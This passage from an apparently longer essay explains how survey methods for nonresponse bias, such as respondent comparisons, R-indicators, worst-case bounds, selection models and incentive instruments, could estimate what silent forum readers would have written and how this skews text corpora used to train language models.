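In *Correction for nonignorable nonresponse bias in the estimation of turnout*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption against a known figure. They used a postal survey that asked Americans whether they had voted in the 2020 presidential election. Of the 3,892 people in their analysis, 1,312 answered the first invitation, 495 answered a later one and 2,085 never answered.

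Among those who answered, 85.8% said they had voted. When the researchers used the late group to represent people who never answered, the estimate fell only to 83.8%, although official turnout was 66.4%. These figures imply that turnout was roughly 87% in the early group, 82% in the late group and 50% among people who never answered. The difference between the early and late groups correctly suggested that nonrespondents voted less, but it was far too small to show how much less. Some of the gap between the 83.8% estimate and official turnout may come from people who falsely said they had voted.

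Li and colleagues then tried a weaker assumption, that having voted raised people's willingness to respond by the same factor in both rounds. This gave an estimate of 66.6%, very close to the official figure, but with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 81%.

Comparing early and late respondents can also miss a skew that affects only one subject. In a 1997 telephone survey, interviewers called back people who had refused to take part and persuaded some of them. Pew Research Center's *Survey Findings* reports that these reluctant people closely resembled the willing ones in age, education, party and ideology. But among white respondents, 68% of the reluctant group opposed a national apology for slavery, compared with 53% of the willing group.

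The race of the interviewers could have affected this result, since white people may answer such questions differently depending on the interviewer's race. Black interviewers had questioned most of the willing group, while interviewers who were not black had questioned most of the reluctant group. The gap remained when Pew looked only at interviews by people who were not black, with opposition at 74% in the reluctant group and 59% in the willing group.

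On a forum, the equivalent would be to compare early and late comments in a thread, using only their timestamps. But late commenters haven't had a reminder, and they may live in another time zone or have found the thread through a search engine. The main confound is that they have more comments to read before they write, and those comments can influence them as an interviewer might. Someone who knows the answer may also say nothing because an earlier commenter has already given it. A fairer comparison would be between people who answered without a notification from the site and people who answered only after receiving one, as long as both groups saw the same comments.

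### Asking the people who stayed silent

Researchers can go back to people who stayed silent and ask them what they think. Roberts, Vandenplas and Herzing (2020) studied an example from Switzerland in *A Validation of R-Indicators as a Measure of the Risk of Bias*. The 2010 European Social Survey selected 2,850 people there and interviewed 1,506 of them. Later, 583 of the other 1,344 answered a short follow-up questionnaire.

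People in the main survey and the follow-up differed in their attitudes even after the researchers weighted the answers using age, nationality and other facts from population registers. In the main survey, 54% completely trusted the justice system, compared with 45% in the follow-up. The figures for satisfaction with democracy were 69% and 57%.

However, 761 people answered neither questionnaire. The people who answered the follow-up seemed more similar to the main respondents than to these 761, so the follow-up probably understated the bias. The National Research Council warns that a follow-up needs a high response rate, which makes it expensive.

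A forum could invite a random sample of people who had opened a thread without replying and ask what they would have written. Kim and colleagues did something close to this, but with members of the public rather than each thread's own readers. The forum would need a record of which accounts had opened the thread. It would also have to ask soon afterwards, so the method can't recover what the silent readers of a ten-year-old thread would have said. The main confound is that people may write differently when asked, for instance more briefly or politely.

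### Comparing repliers with a benchmark

Survey researchers also compare their results with a reliable outside source. The National Research Council cites a Belgian health survey with a response rate of 61%. Its estimate of how many people were in poor health was 19% lower than the figure from the census, which 96.5% of people had answered. Such a comparison assumes that both sources measured the same thing at about the same time, and that the outside source is accurate.

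No census records how often people would answer a stranger's question with "I don't know." To get a benchmark for a forum's replies, researchers would have to show the same posts to a representative sample of the forum's readers and require each of them to reply. A national sample would mix the effect of who chooses to reply with the effect of who sees the posts. For example, replies on a forum for appliance engineers would be better informed than the public's even if every member answered every question.

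### How evenly different groups reply

Sometimes researchers know certain traits of everyone they contacted but not the silent people's answers. They can then check whether some groups respond more than others. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, summarise this in a single number, the R-indicator:

R-indicator = 1 − 2S

where S is the standard deviation of people's probabilities of responding. If everybody is equally likely to respond, S is 0 and the indicator is 1. If half of the people always respond and the other half never do, S is 0.5 and the indicator is 0. In practice, researchers estimate the probabilities from traits such as age and region.

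A forum could calculate the indicator from each reader's country, account age and past posting frequency. But these traits may have little to do with what people would say. In crowd B, if unsure readers are spread evenly across countries and account ages, the reply rate will be the same in every group and the indicator will be 1, even though unsure readers almost never reply.

Roberts and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in the Swiss data. The response probabilities they estimated from register data had no significant correlation with trust in justice or with how often people met socially, yet the follow-up showed bias in both.

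Second, the indicator stays high when very few people reply. If a researcher could somehow divide crowd B by the answers people would give, the reply rates would be 8%, 6% and 0.8%. Their standard deviation is about 0.033, so the indicator would be 0.93, which looks excellent. With an average reply rate of 4%, it could never fall below about 0.61.

Dividing the standard deviation by the average reply rate avoids the second problem. The result, called the coefficient of variation, also limits how large the bias can be:

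|bias| ≤ (S / average reply rate) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the thing being measured. For crowd B, the coefficient is 0.033 / 0.04, or about 0.82. Half of the readers are unsure, so σ is 0.5 and the share of unsure replies could be wrong by up to 41 percentage points. It is in fact wrong by 40. If the researcher had to rely on country and account age, though, the coefficient would again be close to zero.

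R-indicators began as a tool for surveys based on random samples. *R-indicators for Assessing Representativeness for Survey and Non-survey Data* (Shlomo, 2025) also covers administrative records and non-random samples, which are closer to a pretraining corpus.

### Do the results change when more people reply?

If an estimate shifts as more people respond, the later respondents must differ from the earlier ones. If it stays the same, the people who never responded may be similar to those who did, or the extra effort to get responses may have reached only more people like the earlier respondents.

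Schouten and colleagues describe a Dutch survey whose respondents became slightly less representative as the response rate rose. Official registers showed that 12.1% of the people selected received a social allowance and 15.0% had a parent born abroad. After one month, 47.2% had responded, and the shares among them were 10.5% and 12.9%. After two months, 59.7% had responded, and the shares had fallen to 10.4% and 12.5%, further from those for everyone selected.

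The National Research Council summarises another comparison, between a survey with a 25% response rate and a more thorough one that reached 50%. Their results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 questions and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven. The Council also cites a review of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the size of the bias.

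To use this check on a forum, researchers could divide the number of people who replied to each post by the number who viewed it, then see whether the mix of replies changes with this reply rate. The main confound is that posts with high and low reply rates differ in other ways. Suppose 1,000 people open an easy question and 80 reply, while 1,000 open an obscure one and 10 reply. The gap could arise because people who don't know the answer stay silent, or because the obscure question is boring. View counts can also include bots, repeat visits and people who read only the title.

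Programs that predict replies could help researchers find posts that received fewer replies than expected. But much of the research on these programs concerns the shape or popularity of a discussion, not the people who stay out of it. In *The Branch Not Taken*, Meital, Rokach and colleagues (2024) trained a program to predict whether a new Reddit comment would answer the last comment in a chain or go back to an earlier one. The program starts with a comment that somebody has already posted, so it can't predict who will stay silent.

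Their results do show how much timing and structure matter. On Change My View, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, the full program scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A version that used only non-text features, such as response times and thread depth, scored 0.79, and a version that used only the text scored 0.68. Researchers who compare threads with different reply rates would therefore need to match them on timing and structure as well as subject.

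### Counting each author once

A simple way to check for the effect of power users is to compare all the comments in a thread with just one comment from each author. Change My View threads in the data that Meital and colleagues used averaged about 76 comments and 26 authors, or roughly three comments per author. In the earlier example, where people with a wrong answer keep defending it, correct answers make up 30% of the comments but 55% if each author counts once.

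This check requires only a stable name for each author. First comments differ from later ones, which often respond to objections, so the result depends on which comment the researcher keeps for each author. The check can't detect self-selection in the decision to reply, because people who wrote nothing are missing from both versions of the data.

People who post rarely can be a misleading guide to people who never post. In the Reddit experiment by Oswald and colleagues, people who saw the discussion as toxic were more likely to lurk, but those who did comment wrote more than others.

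### Changes that make it easier to reply

Researchers can compare replies before and after a site makes replying easier or harder. Suppose a forum stops requiring registration to comment, and the share of blunt replies to similar posts falls from 74% to 68%. On a comparable forum that still requires registration, the share falls from 74% to 73% over the same period. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves a fall of 5 percentage points, which suggests that the people registration had deterred are less blunt than those who already commented.

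The calculation assumes that both forums would otherwise have changed by the same amount and that registration affects only who replies. The second assumption is the main weakness, because people may write more freely when they have no account to protect, and the easier rules may attract people who had never read the forum. The Airbnb change that temporarily hid reviews had a similar problem.

### Text in which people have to answer

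Interview guests, court witnesses and customer support agents normally have to say something when asked a question. If they say "I don't know" much more often than forum users do when answering similar questions, that would suggest that people on forums keep quiet when they don't know.

The main confound is that these people have different roles. Interviewers choose guests who are likely to know the answer, witnesses speak under oath, and support agents may follow a script and lose their jobs if they are rude. A better comparison would follow the same people in both settings. For example, some software developers answer questions on public forums and also work on support desks where every request needs a response. The subject would also stay the same, although an employer might still influence the tone.

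Even when participants are required to answer, people still choose whether to take part. In *Who Is Missing?*, Kwak, An and Park (2022) examined 2,232 recorded conversations that a Korean government institute had collected as a language resource. The institute paid each participant about $17 and aimed to recruit equal numbers of men and women in each age group, but it ended up with 2,064 women and 675 men.

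Participants also chose their topic in advance, from a list that included sports, family and 13 news articles, so they could avoid subjects they had nothing to say about. Once a conversation started, some people still said less than others. Women in most age groups spoke for less time with strangers than with people they knew, while the difference for men was not statistically significant. Using text like this can reduce self-selection in individual replies, but people still decide whether to join and how much to say.

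### What a corpus keeps

Most of these checks need more than the text of the replies. *WikiConv* (Hua, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2018) shows how much more a corpus can include. It reconstructs 91 million English conversations between Wikipedia's volunteer editors from the saved history of every discussion page. For each comment, it records the author, the comment it answered and any later edits, deletions or restorations.

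About a third of all actions on the English pages are not visible in the final version. The researchers estimate that other editors deleted nearly 33% of toxic comments and more than 82% of severely toxic ones within a day. Someone who had only the final pages might wrongly conclude that hostile editors rarely post, because others had removed their comments. WikiConv lets researchers separate what people chose to post from what survived, but it does not record how many people read a discussion without taking part.

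Pretraining corpora usually keep much less. When developers store a forum page as plain text, names and dates may remain in the text, but software may no longer be able to match them to the right comments.

| Check | Information it needs | WikiConv | Plain text of a forum page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early against late replies | Time of each comment | Yes | Sometimes |
| One reply per author | A stable name for each author | Yes | Sometimes |
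| Separating deletion from silence | Deleted comments | Yes | No |
| Reply rates | Number of readers | No | Rarely |
| Follow-up of silent readers | A way to contact them | No | No |

Filtering can remove even the information that the page contained. The Reddit text in *FlexOlmo*, for instance, includes only the top-scoring direct reply to each post, so researchers can't use it to compare early replies with late ones. They would do better to run these checks on the unfiltered archive.

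Selection is easier to study when researchers can see what was left out. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examines which comments Reddit's AI search tool, Reddit Answers, picks from a thread. The rejected comments are still on the page, so the study could compare them with the chosen ones. A comment whose score ranked one standard deviation higher within its thread had 2.88 times the odds of selection, and the tool tended to pass over accounts of personal experience. Researchers can't make this comparison for self-selection, because they can't observe comments that people never wrote.

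### Has anyone run these checks on training text?

No published study seems to have applied nonresponse diagnostics to a pretraining corpus. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) compares bias in training data to an incomplete sampling frame, the list from which a survey draws its sample. The comparison concerns groups underrepresented online, such as rural populations, rather than readers who choose not to reply.

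*Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses methods for nonresponse, but applies them to missing answers from language models. The researchers asked models survey questions while describing the user as liberal, neutral or conservative, and some responses were unusable. They checked whether the effect of the user's politics remained when they compared only questions with usable answers for both liberal and conservative users. They also calculated how much the missing answers could change the result in the worst case. For one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, the direction of the effect was uncertain.

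Student feedback is another close case, because people can choose whether to comment on a course. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (Eicher and da Silva, 2026) reviews 421 studies that used software to analyse such comments. The most common task, in 300 of them, was judging how positive or negative a comment is (sentiment analysis). Student comments would also be a good place to try nonresponse checks. A university knows who took each course and often has their grades, so it could compare the students who commented with those who didn't.

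The main obstacle is probably missing data rather than the size of pretraining corpora. Deas and colleagues searched more than 16 terabytes of compressed text across 12 corpora for African American Language, which was possible because a dialect is visible in the text itself. To study people who read without replying, researchers would need the forums' records of who had read each thread.

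## Can its size be estimated when the silent left no text?

Knowing who stayed silent does not reveal what they would have said. In Bailey's polling example, 40% approval in a survey could reflect true approval of 60% or 20%. If a pollster contacted 1,000 people and 100 answered, 40 approving and 60 disapproving, the pollster would still not know how the other 900 would have answered.

| True approval | Approvers | Share of them who answer | Disapprovers | Share of them who answer |
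| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 200 | 20% | 800 | 7.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 10% | 600 | 10% |
| 60% | 600 | 6.7% | 400 | 15% |

Every row produces the same 40 approvals and 60 disapprovals. The pollster observes two numbers, a response rate of 10% and approval of 40% among respondents, but has three unknowns: true approval, the response rate of approvers and the response rate of disapprovers. Interviewing a million people the same way would not help. The pollster has to accept a range of answers, add an assumption or collect a different kind of data.

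### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious approach assumes nothing about the silent people. Let y be 1 if a reader's reply would have some feature, such as expressing uncertainty, and 0 if not. Then

P(y = 1) = P(y = 1 | R = 1) × P(R = 1) + P(y = 1 | R = 0) × P(R = 0)

If the site counts its readers, the only unknown on the right is P(y = 1 | R = 0), the share of silent readers whose reply would have the feature. Setting it to 0 gives the lowest possible share among all readers, and setting it to 1 gives the highest. These bounds differ by P(R = 0), the share of readers who stay silent. In the washing machine thread, 4 of the 1,000 readers said they were unsure and 960 said nothing, so between 0.4% and 96.4% of readers could have been unsure.

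*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies this reasoning to a *New York Times*/Siena College election poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, or about 1.4%. Of those who named one of the two candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump. The published margin of sampling error was 2.8 percentage points, but the worst-case bounds on Trump's support run from 0.7% to 99.4%.

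If a pollster must report a single number and knows nothing about the nonrespondents, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the bounds, which minimizes the largest possible error. In this poll the midpoint is almost exactly 50%, and it would have been close to 50% whatever the respondents had said. Dominitz and Manski's "total margin of error", which combines chance variation with the largest possible bias, is 49 points.

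Knowing something about the silent people narrows the range. For example, if we assume that silent readers of the washing machine thread are at least as likely to be unsure as those who replied, the lower bound rises from 0.4% to 10%. But even an assumption about the direction of the bias can be wrong, as the Norwegian survey described below shows.

### Assuming how strongly the answer affects replying

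In a sensitivity analysis, researchers assume a particular strength of self-selection, calculate the result and repeat the calculation with other strengths. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable*, express the strength as

η = log [odds of replying for people with answer y / odds of replying for people with answer 0]

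where the odds of replying are the probability of replying divided by the probability of staying silent, and the comparison is between people who are alike in everything observed. If replies are missing at random (MAR), η is zero.

Suppose the odds that an unsure reader of the washing machine thread replies are 1/k of the odds for other readers. The odds of being unsure are 4 to 36 among repliers, so they are 4k to 36 among silent readers.

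| How many times lower unsure readers' odds of replying are | Share of all readers who are unsure |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (no self-selection) | 10% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 5 | 35% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 67% |

Crowd A corresponds to the top row, and crowd B is close to the row for 10. Each chosen strength gives exactly one answer, but the forty replies fit every row equally well. The analysis is therefore most useful for testing a particular claim. For example, the claim that most readers of the thread had a definite opinion is wrong only if unsure readers' odds of replying are about a tenth of the other readers' odds, or less. Other evidence is needed to judge whether that is plausible.

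### Selection models

Selection models try to estimate the strength instead of assuming it. In the best-known version, which the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s, everyone has some hidden willingness to respond, and those above a threshold do so. Willingness may be correlated with the answer. If both follow bell curves (more precisely, a joint normal distribution), then

average among respondents = μ + c × λ(p)

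Here μ is the average for everyone, c is the strength of the selection and p is the response rate. The term λ(p) is the average willingness to respond among the most willing fraction p of people, in standard deviations above the mean. It is large when few people respond and zero when everyone does.

A single response rate gives one equation with two unknowns, μ and c. The Airbnb coupon experiment provides two rates, 24.19% with an average rating of 4.48 stars and 37.05% with an average of 4.41. The values of λ are 1.29 and 1.02, so c is about 0.26 and μ is about 4.15 stars. Fradkin and Holtz did not make this calculation, which depends heavily on the assumption of bell curves. If ratings instead fall in a straight line from the guest keenest to write a review to the least keen, the same figures give an average of 4.07 stars across all guests. The two results are close, but both depend on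 guesses about the 63% of guests who ignored even the coupon.

Researchers can fit a selection model with only one response rate by relying entirely on the assumed shape of the curves. In *Randomized Response Instruments* (2024), a chapter of a book on polling, Bailey advises that even the correct mathematical form is not enough for such a model, and that researchers also need a response instrument.

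They can create one by randomly varying the incentives they offer. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) did this in a survey of academic researchers, sending some people a plain invitation and others an offer of incentives followed by two reminders. The response rate was 1.9% with the least encouragement and about 4.5% with the most. This variation allows a Heckman correction, but more than 95% of people stayed silent even with the most encouragement, so the estimate still depends on extrapolating far beyond the people who replied.

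### A reward for replying

A forum could create a response instrument in a similar way. Suppose it shows a new post to two large, randomly chosen groups of readers and offers one group a small reward for replying. In both groups, 20% of readers would write something hostile if they replied. Without the reward, these hostile readers reply with probability 0.10 and the rest with probability 0.04. The reward multiplies everyone's odds of replying by 5, so the odds for hostile readers rise from 1/9 to 5/9, a probability of about 0.36.

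| Per 1,000 readers | No reward | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies from the 200 hostile readers | 20 | 71.4 |
| Replies from the 800 others | 32 | 137.9 |
| Reply rate | 5.2% | 20.9% |
| Hostile share of replies | 38.5% | 34.1% |

Researchers would see the replies but would not know that 200 readers were hostile. Worst-case bounds would be of little use to them. The hostile share could be anywhere from 2% to 96.8% in the unrewarded group and from 7.1% to 86.2% in the rewarded group. Because the groups were chosen at random, the narrower range applies to both.

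The fall from 38.5% to 34.1% is more informative. If replying did not depend on hostility, the reward would bring in more replies with the same mix. To work out the hostile share of readers, let h be that share, a and b the unrewarded reply probabilities of hostile and other readers, and k the number by which the reward multiplies the odds. Then

h × a = 0.020

(1 − h) × b = 0.032

h × ka / (1 − a + ka) = 0.0714

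(1 − h) × kb / (1 − b + kb) = 0.1379

The four equations have four unknowns, and the only solution is h = 0.20, a = 0.10, b = 0.04 and k = 5. One way to find it is to try different values of h and calculate how much the reward must have multiplied each group's odds.

| Assumed share of hostile readers | Multiplier for hostile readers | Multiplier for the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10.0 | 4.9 |
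| 20% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 38.5% | 4.2 | 5.3 |

The two multipliers match only when 20% of readers are hostile. The researchers can therefore estimate, without any text from the silent readers, how many of them would have been hostile.

But they have to assume that the multipliers match. Sun and colleagues show that without this assumption, when the answer and the instrument each have two possible values, the model has six unknowns: the share of people with the answer of interest, the share offered the instrument, and four response probabilities. The data supply only five independent equations. The model becomes solvable if the instrument changes everyone's log odds of responding by the same amount, whatever their answer.

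The estimate can be badly wrong if the reward affects hostile readers slightly differently from other readers. Suppose it multiplies hostile readers' odds of replying by 5 but other readers' odds by only 4. The hostile share of replies is then 38.5% in both groups, and the calculation gives 38.5% as the share among readers, as if there were no self-selection. If the reward instead multiplies other readers' odds by 6, the estimate is 15%.

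Chance variation also affects the estimate, because the method depends on a small difference between two percentages. With 10,000 readers in each group, the 95% margin of error around the 20% estimate would be roughly 10 percentage points either way, and with 100,000 it would be about 3 points.

The reward must also leave the content of the replies unchanged. Sun and colleagues illustrate this condition with a study of HIV in Mochudi, Botswana, where some people refused to be tested. They used the interviewer's gender, age and experience as instruments, which might affect whether someone agrees to a test but can't affect whether that person has HIV. A reward for writing a comment could more easily affect its content.

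### Bailey's political survey

Bailey uses the same logic for political opinions, with an equation that can also include known characteristics such as age and education:

log odds of responding = γ₀ + γ_Z Z + γ_X X + γ_Y Y

Z is the instrument, X is the known characteristics and Y is the opinion. Conventional weighting assumes γ_Y is zero. Bailey allows γ_Y to take any value but assumes Z and Y do not interact, and so leaves out a term that multiplies them.

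Ordinary regression can't estimate this equation because Y is missing for everyone who didn't respond. Bailey instead searches for values of γ that satisfy a set of estimating equations. If π is a person's estimated probability of responding and each respondent counts 1/π times, then, summing over all N people in the sample,

Σ R/π = N

Σ RZ/π = Σ Z

Σ RX/π = Σ X

Σ (RY/π) × (Z − Ẑ) = 0

The first three equations make the weighted respondents match the full sample in number, in the share assigned to the instrument and in known characteristics. The last equation requires that opinions be unrelated to the instrument after weighting. In it, Ẑ is the value of Z expected from a person's characteristics, which under random assignment is close to the share of people given the treatment.

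The reward example shows how the last equation determines γ_Y. If γ_Y were zero, every unrewarded reply would count about 19 times and every rewarded reply about 4.8 times. The weighted hostile share would be 38.5% in the unrewarded group and 34.1% in the rewarded group, which can't be right for two random samples of the same readers. With the correct γ_Y, an unrewarded hostile reply counts 10 times and any other unrewarded reply 25 times. The corresponding weights for rewarded replies are 2.8 and 5.8. Both groups then contain 200 hostile readers and 800 others.

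Researchers can also use the instrument to predict the silent people's answers, by adjusting the respondents' answers for the estimated γ_Y. Bailey combines this prediction with weighting in a doubly robust estimate, which is accurate in large samples if either the weighting model or the prediction model is right. Researchers must still correctly specify the form of opinion's effect on responding.

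The March 2019 survey used an online panel of Americans run by the polling company Ipsos. About half of the 3,573 people received political questions in the usual way. The rest first had to choose whether to discuss politics, sports, movies or health, and Bailey counted those who didn't pick politics as nonrespondents. The response rate was 61% in the first group and 22% in the second.

| Group and opinion | Conventional weighting | Allowing opinion to affect response |
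| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone: "absolutely certain" to vote in November | 75% | about 57% |
| White Midwesterners: approve of Trump | 43% | 58% |
| White Republicans: strongly approve of Trump | 49% | 34% |
| White Democrats: do not strongly disapprove of Trump | 13% | 35% |

Bailey summarises the gap in Midwestern support for Trump as 10 percentage points, although the detailed figures for white Midwesterners imply 15. Nationally, the method made little difference to the estimate of Trump's approval. Self-selection can distort the results for particular groups while leaving the overall average nearly correct. The adjusted figures also suggest that silent members of both parties were more moderate than those who responded, which fits the evidence that frequent commenters hold more polarised views.

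No independent record of these opinions was available to check the estimates against, and the instrument looks vulnerable. In the group that received the usual questions, almost all the nonrespondents never logged in, so they presumably didn't know that the survey was about politics. In the other group, most nonrespondents had seen the choice of topics and picked one other than politics. Political opinions could easily matter more to the choice of topic than to logging in. This interaction would make the method correct too much, because it would treat a bias that the menu created as evidence of a similar bias in the ordinary survey.

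Bailey warns that an instrument that attracts only one side could produce a worse estimate than conventional weighting. A forum's reward would therefore have to appeal equally to readers with different things to say. Bailey also advises treating these models as part of a set of diagnostic tools.

### A test against official records

A survey in Norway shows how badly these methods can fail. For *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) worked with the national statistics agency, which invited a random sample of adults to answer questions about their work soon after the COVID-19 lockdown of March 2020. People who took part online had a randomly assigned chance, from 0% to 10%, of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Participation was 45.7% with no incentive and 51.6% among those with the highest chances. The agency also had tax and employment records for everyone it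 invited, so the researchers could apply each method to the participants alone and then check the estimates against those records.

| Method | Share employed before the lockdown |
| --- | --- |
| Official records | 57% |
| Participants offered no incentive | 63% |
| Worst-case bounds | 30% to 83% |
| Bounds that also use the random incentives | 34% to 83% |
| Selection model with a straight line | 77% |
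| Heckman selection model | 83% |

Both selection models were further from the truth than the uncorrected survey. Nonparticipants were less likely to have jobs, but the higher incentive had mostly persuaded people with jobs to take part, so the models estimated an even higher employment rate among people who still did not. Bounds that assumed only the direction of the bias, based on the effect of the incentives, missed the truth for all six measures of employment and earnings.

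Reminders had the opposite effect from incentives. Of the people who responded early without needing an incentive, 65% had been employed before the lockdown. The estimate was 92% for early respondents who took part only because of the incentive, and 55% for those who joined after a late reminder. Dutz and colleagues suggest that some nonparticipants had seen the invitation and decided it wasn't worth their time, while others had never noticed it.

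They then built a model with both kinds of nonparticipant, assuming on the agency's advice that 40% of people never saw the invitation. Its bounds contained the true value for five of the six measures. A version with stronger assumptions gave narrower bounds, but its bounds for average monthly earnings before the lockdown, $4,171 to $4,376, were well above the true figure of $3,096.

*Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (2024) revisits the Norwegian survey, using repeated requests instead of incentives as the instrument. With this approach, researchers can estimate the average answers of the people each request persuades to respond, but they need a further assumption to estimate the answers of those who never respond.

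A forum would face the same difficulty. A reward mainly affects readers who have noticed the offer and think a reply is too much trouble, while a notification may reach people who opened the thread and forgot about it. These two groups may differ from existing repliers in opposite ways. Researchers could randomise both and check whether they give similar estimates. If they don't, ranking readers on a single scale from keen to reluctant is probably too simple.

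### What silence on eBay revealed

Even without an experiment, researchers can sometimes estimate what silent people thought. Dellarocas and Wood (2008), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied eBay, where the buyer and seller in an auction could each rate the other. Their data, described in a 2006 draft of the paper, covered 51,062 rare-coin auctions between April and September 2002. Buyers commented on 68% of the auctions and sellers on 77%. Of the buyers' 34,614 comments, 99% were positive, but the researchers estimated that only 78.9% of buyers were satisfied.

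They could make this estimate because each deal had two potential comments and they knew when either was missing. In a simplified, invented example, traders are either satisfied or dissatisfied, and either say so truthfully or say nothing. When the buyer posts praise, 72% of sellers also post praise, 2% complain and 26% stay silent. When the buyer complains, the figures are 40%, 10% and 50%.

Let s be the probability that a satisfied seller comments and d the probability that a dissatisfied one does. Dividing the share of sellers who posted praise by s gives the share who were satisfied, and dividing the share who complained by d gives the share who were dissatisfied. In each set of auctions the two must add up to 1:

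0.72/s + 0.02/d = 1

0.40/s + 0.10/d = 1

The solution is s = 0.8 and d = 0.2. Sellers were therefore satisfied in 90% of the auctions that buyers praised and 50% of those that buyers complained about. The same calculation works for buyers with the roles reversed. The method requires counting the silent sellers, because the 72% and the 2% are shares of all the auctions in the set, including those where the seller said nothing.

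The actual model has three levels of satisfaction, matching eBay's positive, neutral and negative ratings. Each trader can leave one of three ratings or none, so an auction has 16 possible rating patterns. The frequencies of these patterns give 15 independent equations for 14 unknowns. This basic model estimated that 81.5% of buyers were satisfied.

The simpler model assumes that traders are unaffected by each other's comments, which was unrealistic on eBay because each could see the other's rating before responding. Dellarocas and Wood therefore built a more detailed model that also uses who commented first and how long each person took. In this model, one trader's comment can speed up or slow down the other's.

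| How the buyer felt | Estimated share of buyers | Chance of commenting if the seller has not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 68% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 3% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 79% |

Most of the missing complaints were therefore mild. After a seller had left a positive rating, satisfied buyers commented at more than three times their previous rate, while mildly dissatisfied buyers commented at just over a third of their previous rate. The 79% estimate for very dissatisfied buyers is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 97%.

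The interval for the share of satisfied buyers is narrow, from 78.3% to 79.6%, but it covers only chance variation and assumes the model is correct. If a buyer's silence had nothing to do with the seller's, about 3,700 auctions would have no comment from either, but 6,026 had none. The basic model can explain the excess only by deals that disappointed both sides. But some pairs of traders may stay silent for other reasons. For example, eBay counted repeat ratings from the same partner only once, so two people who had already rated each other had less reason to do it again, however happy they were.

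The assumption that buyers report truthfully is also doubtful. If mildly dissatisfied buyers sometimes posted praise to avoid a bad rating in return, the model would count them as satisfied, and the true satisfaction rate would be lower than 78.9%. Hiding Airbnb reviews until both sides had written one reduced this kind of reciprocity. Dellarocas and Wood acknowledge that their method does not work when people misreport strategically. They had no record of how buyers really felt, so they could not test their estimate as the Norwegian researchers tested theirs.

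Most forums lack the information that makes the eBay method possible. Each eBay auction has exactly one buyer and one seller, and the site records the deal even if neither of them rates it. A forum thread has an unknown number of readers, and most of them have no partner whose comment hints at what they would have said. The closest equivalents are probably private exchanges, such as a session between a volunteer tutor and a student who can rate each other afterwards. Dellarocas and Wood recommend that rating sites publish the number of transactions without feedback, and a forum could similarly publish how many people read each thread without replying.

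### Could the Reddit payments serve as an instrument?

The Reddit experiment by Oswald and colleagues meets some of the requirements for a forum study, because the researchers knew who the lurkers were and paid some groups to comment. The data are publicly available under the title *Reddit discussion field experiment* (2025). But the payments would be a poor instrument for response.

Only two of the six communities were paid, and everyone in a community had the same offer. Leaving aside the two communities with extra moderation, there are six ways to choose which two of the remaining four are paid. If payment had no effect, there would be a one in six chance that both paid communities turned out less hostile than both unpaid ones. Having hundreds of participants doesn't solve this, because people in the same community read and respond to the same comments.

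When payment draws a friendly person into a discussion, everyone else sees the friendly comments and may become friendlier too. Comments from people who would have posted anyway would then change, and the calculation would wrongly count that change as a difference between repliers and silent readers.

Payment may also have changed what people wrote. Only days with a serious comment earned money, so someone who would otherwise have posted a joke or an insult had a reason to write something else. The condition probably also made the offer more attractive to people with something serious to say, so the payment's effect on whether people commented would depend on what they had to say.

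A better experiment would choose individual readers at random, offer the reward for any reply, including "I don't know", and hide other people's replies until each reader had posted or declined. Readers would then all be answering the same post without influencing one another. However, the results would apply only to first replies to a new post, not to the arguments that develop further down a thread.

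The existing data could still help test the methods. Researchers could hide the pre-discussion survey answers of people who never commented, estimate everyone's average from the remaining answers, and compare it with the real average, as in Norway. With so few groups, the test could clearly show only a large error.

### Turning replies into numbers

All of these methods need y to be a number or category, but a forum reply is text. Researchers therefore have to choose features they can measure, such as whether a reply is hostile, recommends a repair or admits ignorance. They then label every reply and estimate the skew in each feature separately. They can't estimate the skew in the text as a whole because there are too many possible replies. Even 20 yes-or-no features can combine in more than a million ways.

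The labels should mean the same thing in both groups. If people write longer replies when they are paid, and a program tends to rate longer replies as more hostile, the reward will seem to attract hostile readers. It would help catch such errors if people labeled a sample from each group without knowing which replies earned a reward. Researchers should also choose the features before they see the results, since a search through hundreds of them would turn up some large differences by chance.

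The assumption of no interaction has to hold for each feature, and it may be reasonable for one but not another. A cash reward might appeal equally to people who prefer to repair a washing machine and people who prefer to replace it. It is less likely to appeal equally to people who know the answer and people who don't, because writing "I don't know" takes only a few seconds and is the easiest way to earn the money.

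For old threads, researchers would have to borrow an estimate from new ones. In the reward example, hostile readers' odds of replying are about 2.7 times those of other readers. Suppose an old thread had 1,000 readers and 40 replies, 16 of them hostile. If the same ratio applied, about 20% of the silent readers and 21% of all readers would have been hostile, compared with 40% of those who replied. This is a sensitivity analysis that uses a measured ratio instead of an assumed one. Its accuracy depends on whether hostility affected replying in the old thread as it does in the new ones, and it requires a count of the old thread's readers.

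## Can a corpus be corrected, and to match whom?

If researchers can estimate how much less often unsure readers reply, developers could use the estimate to correct a corpus. They would first have to choose a target population, which is the group of people, or the standard, that they want a model's replies to represent. Whether a skew is a bias depends on that target. For example, the forty replies to the washing machine question may misrepresent the thousand people who read it and still be a fair sample of people who enjoy giving advice.

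### Whom should the replies represent?

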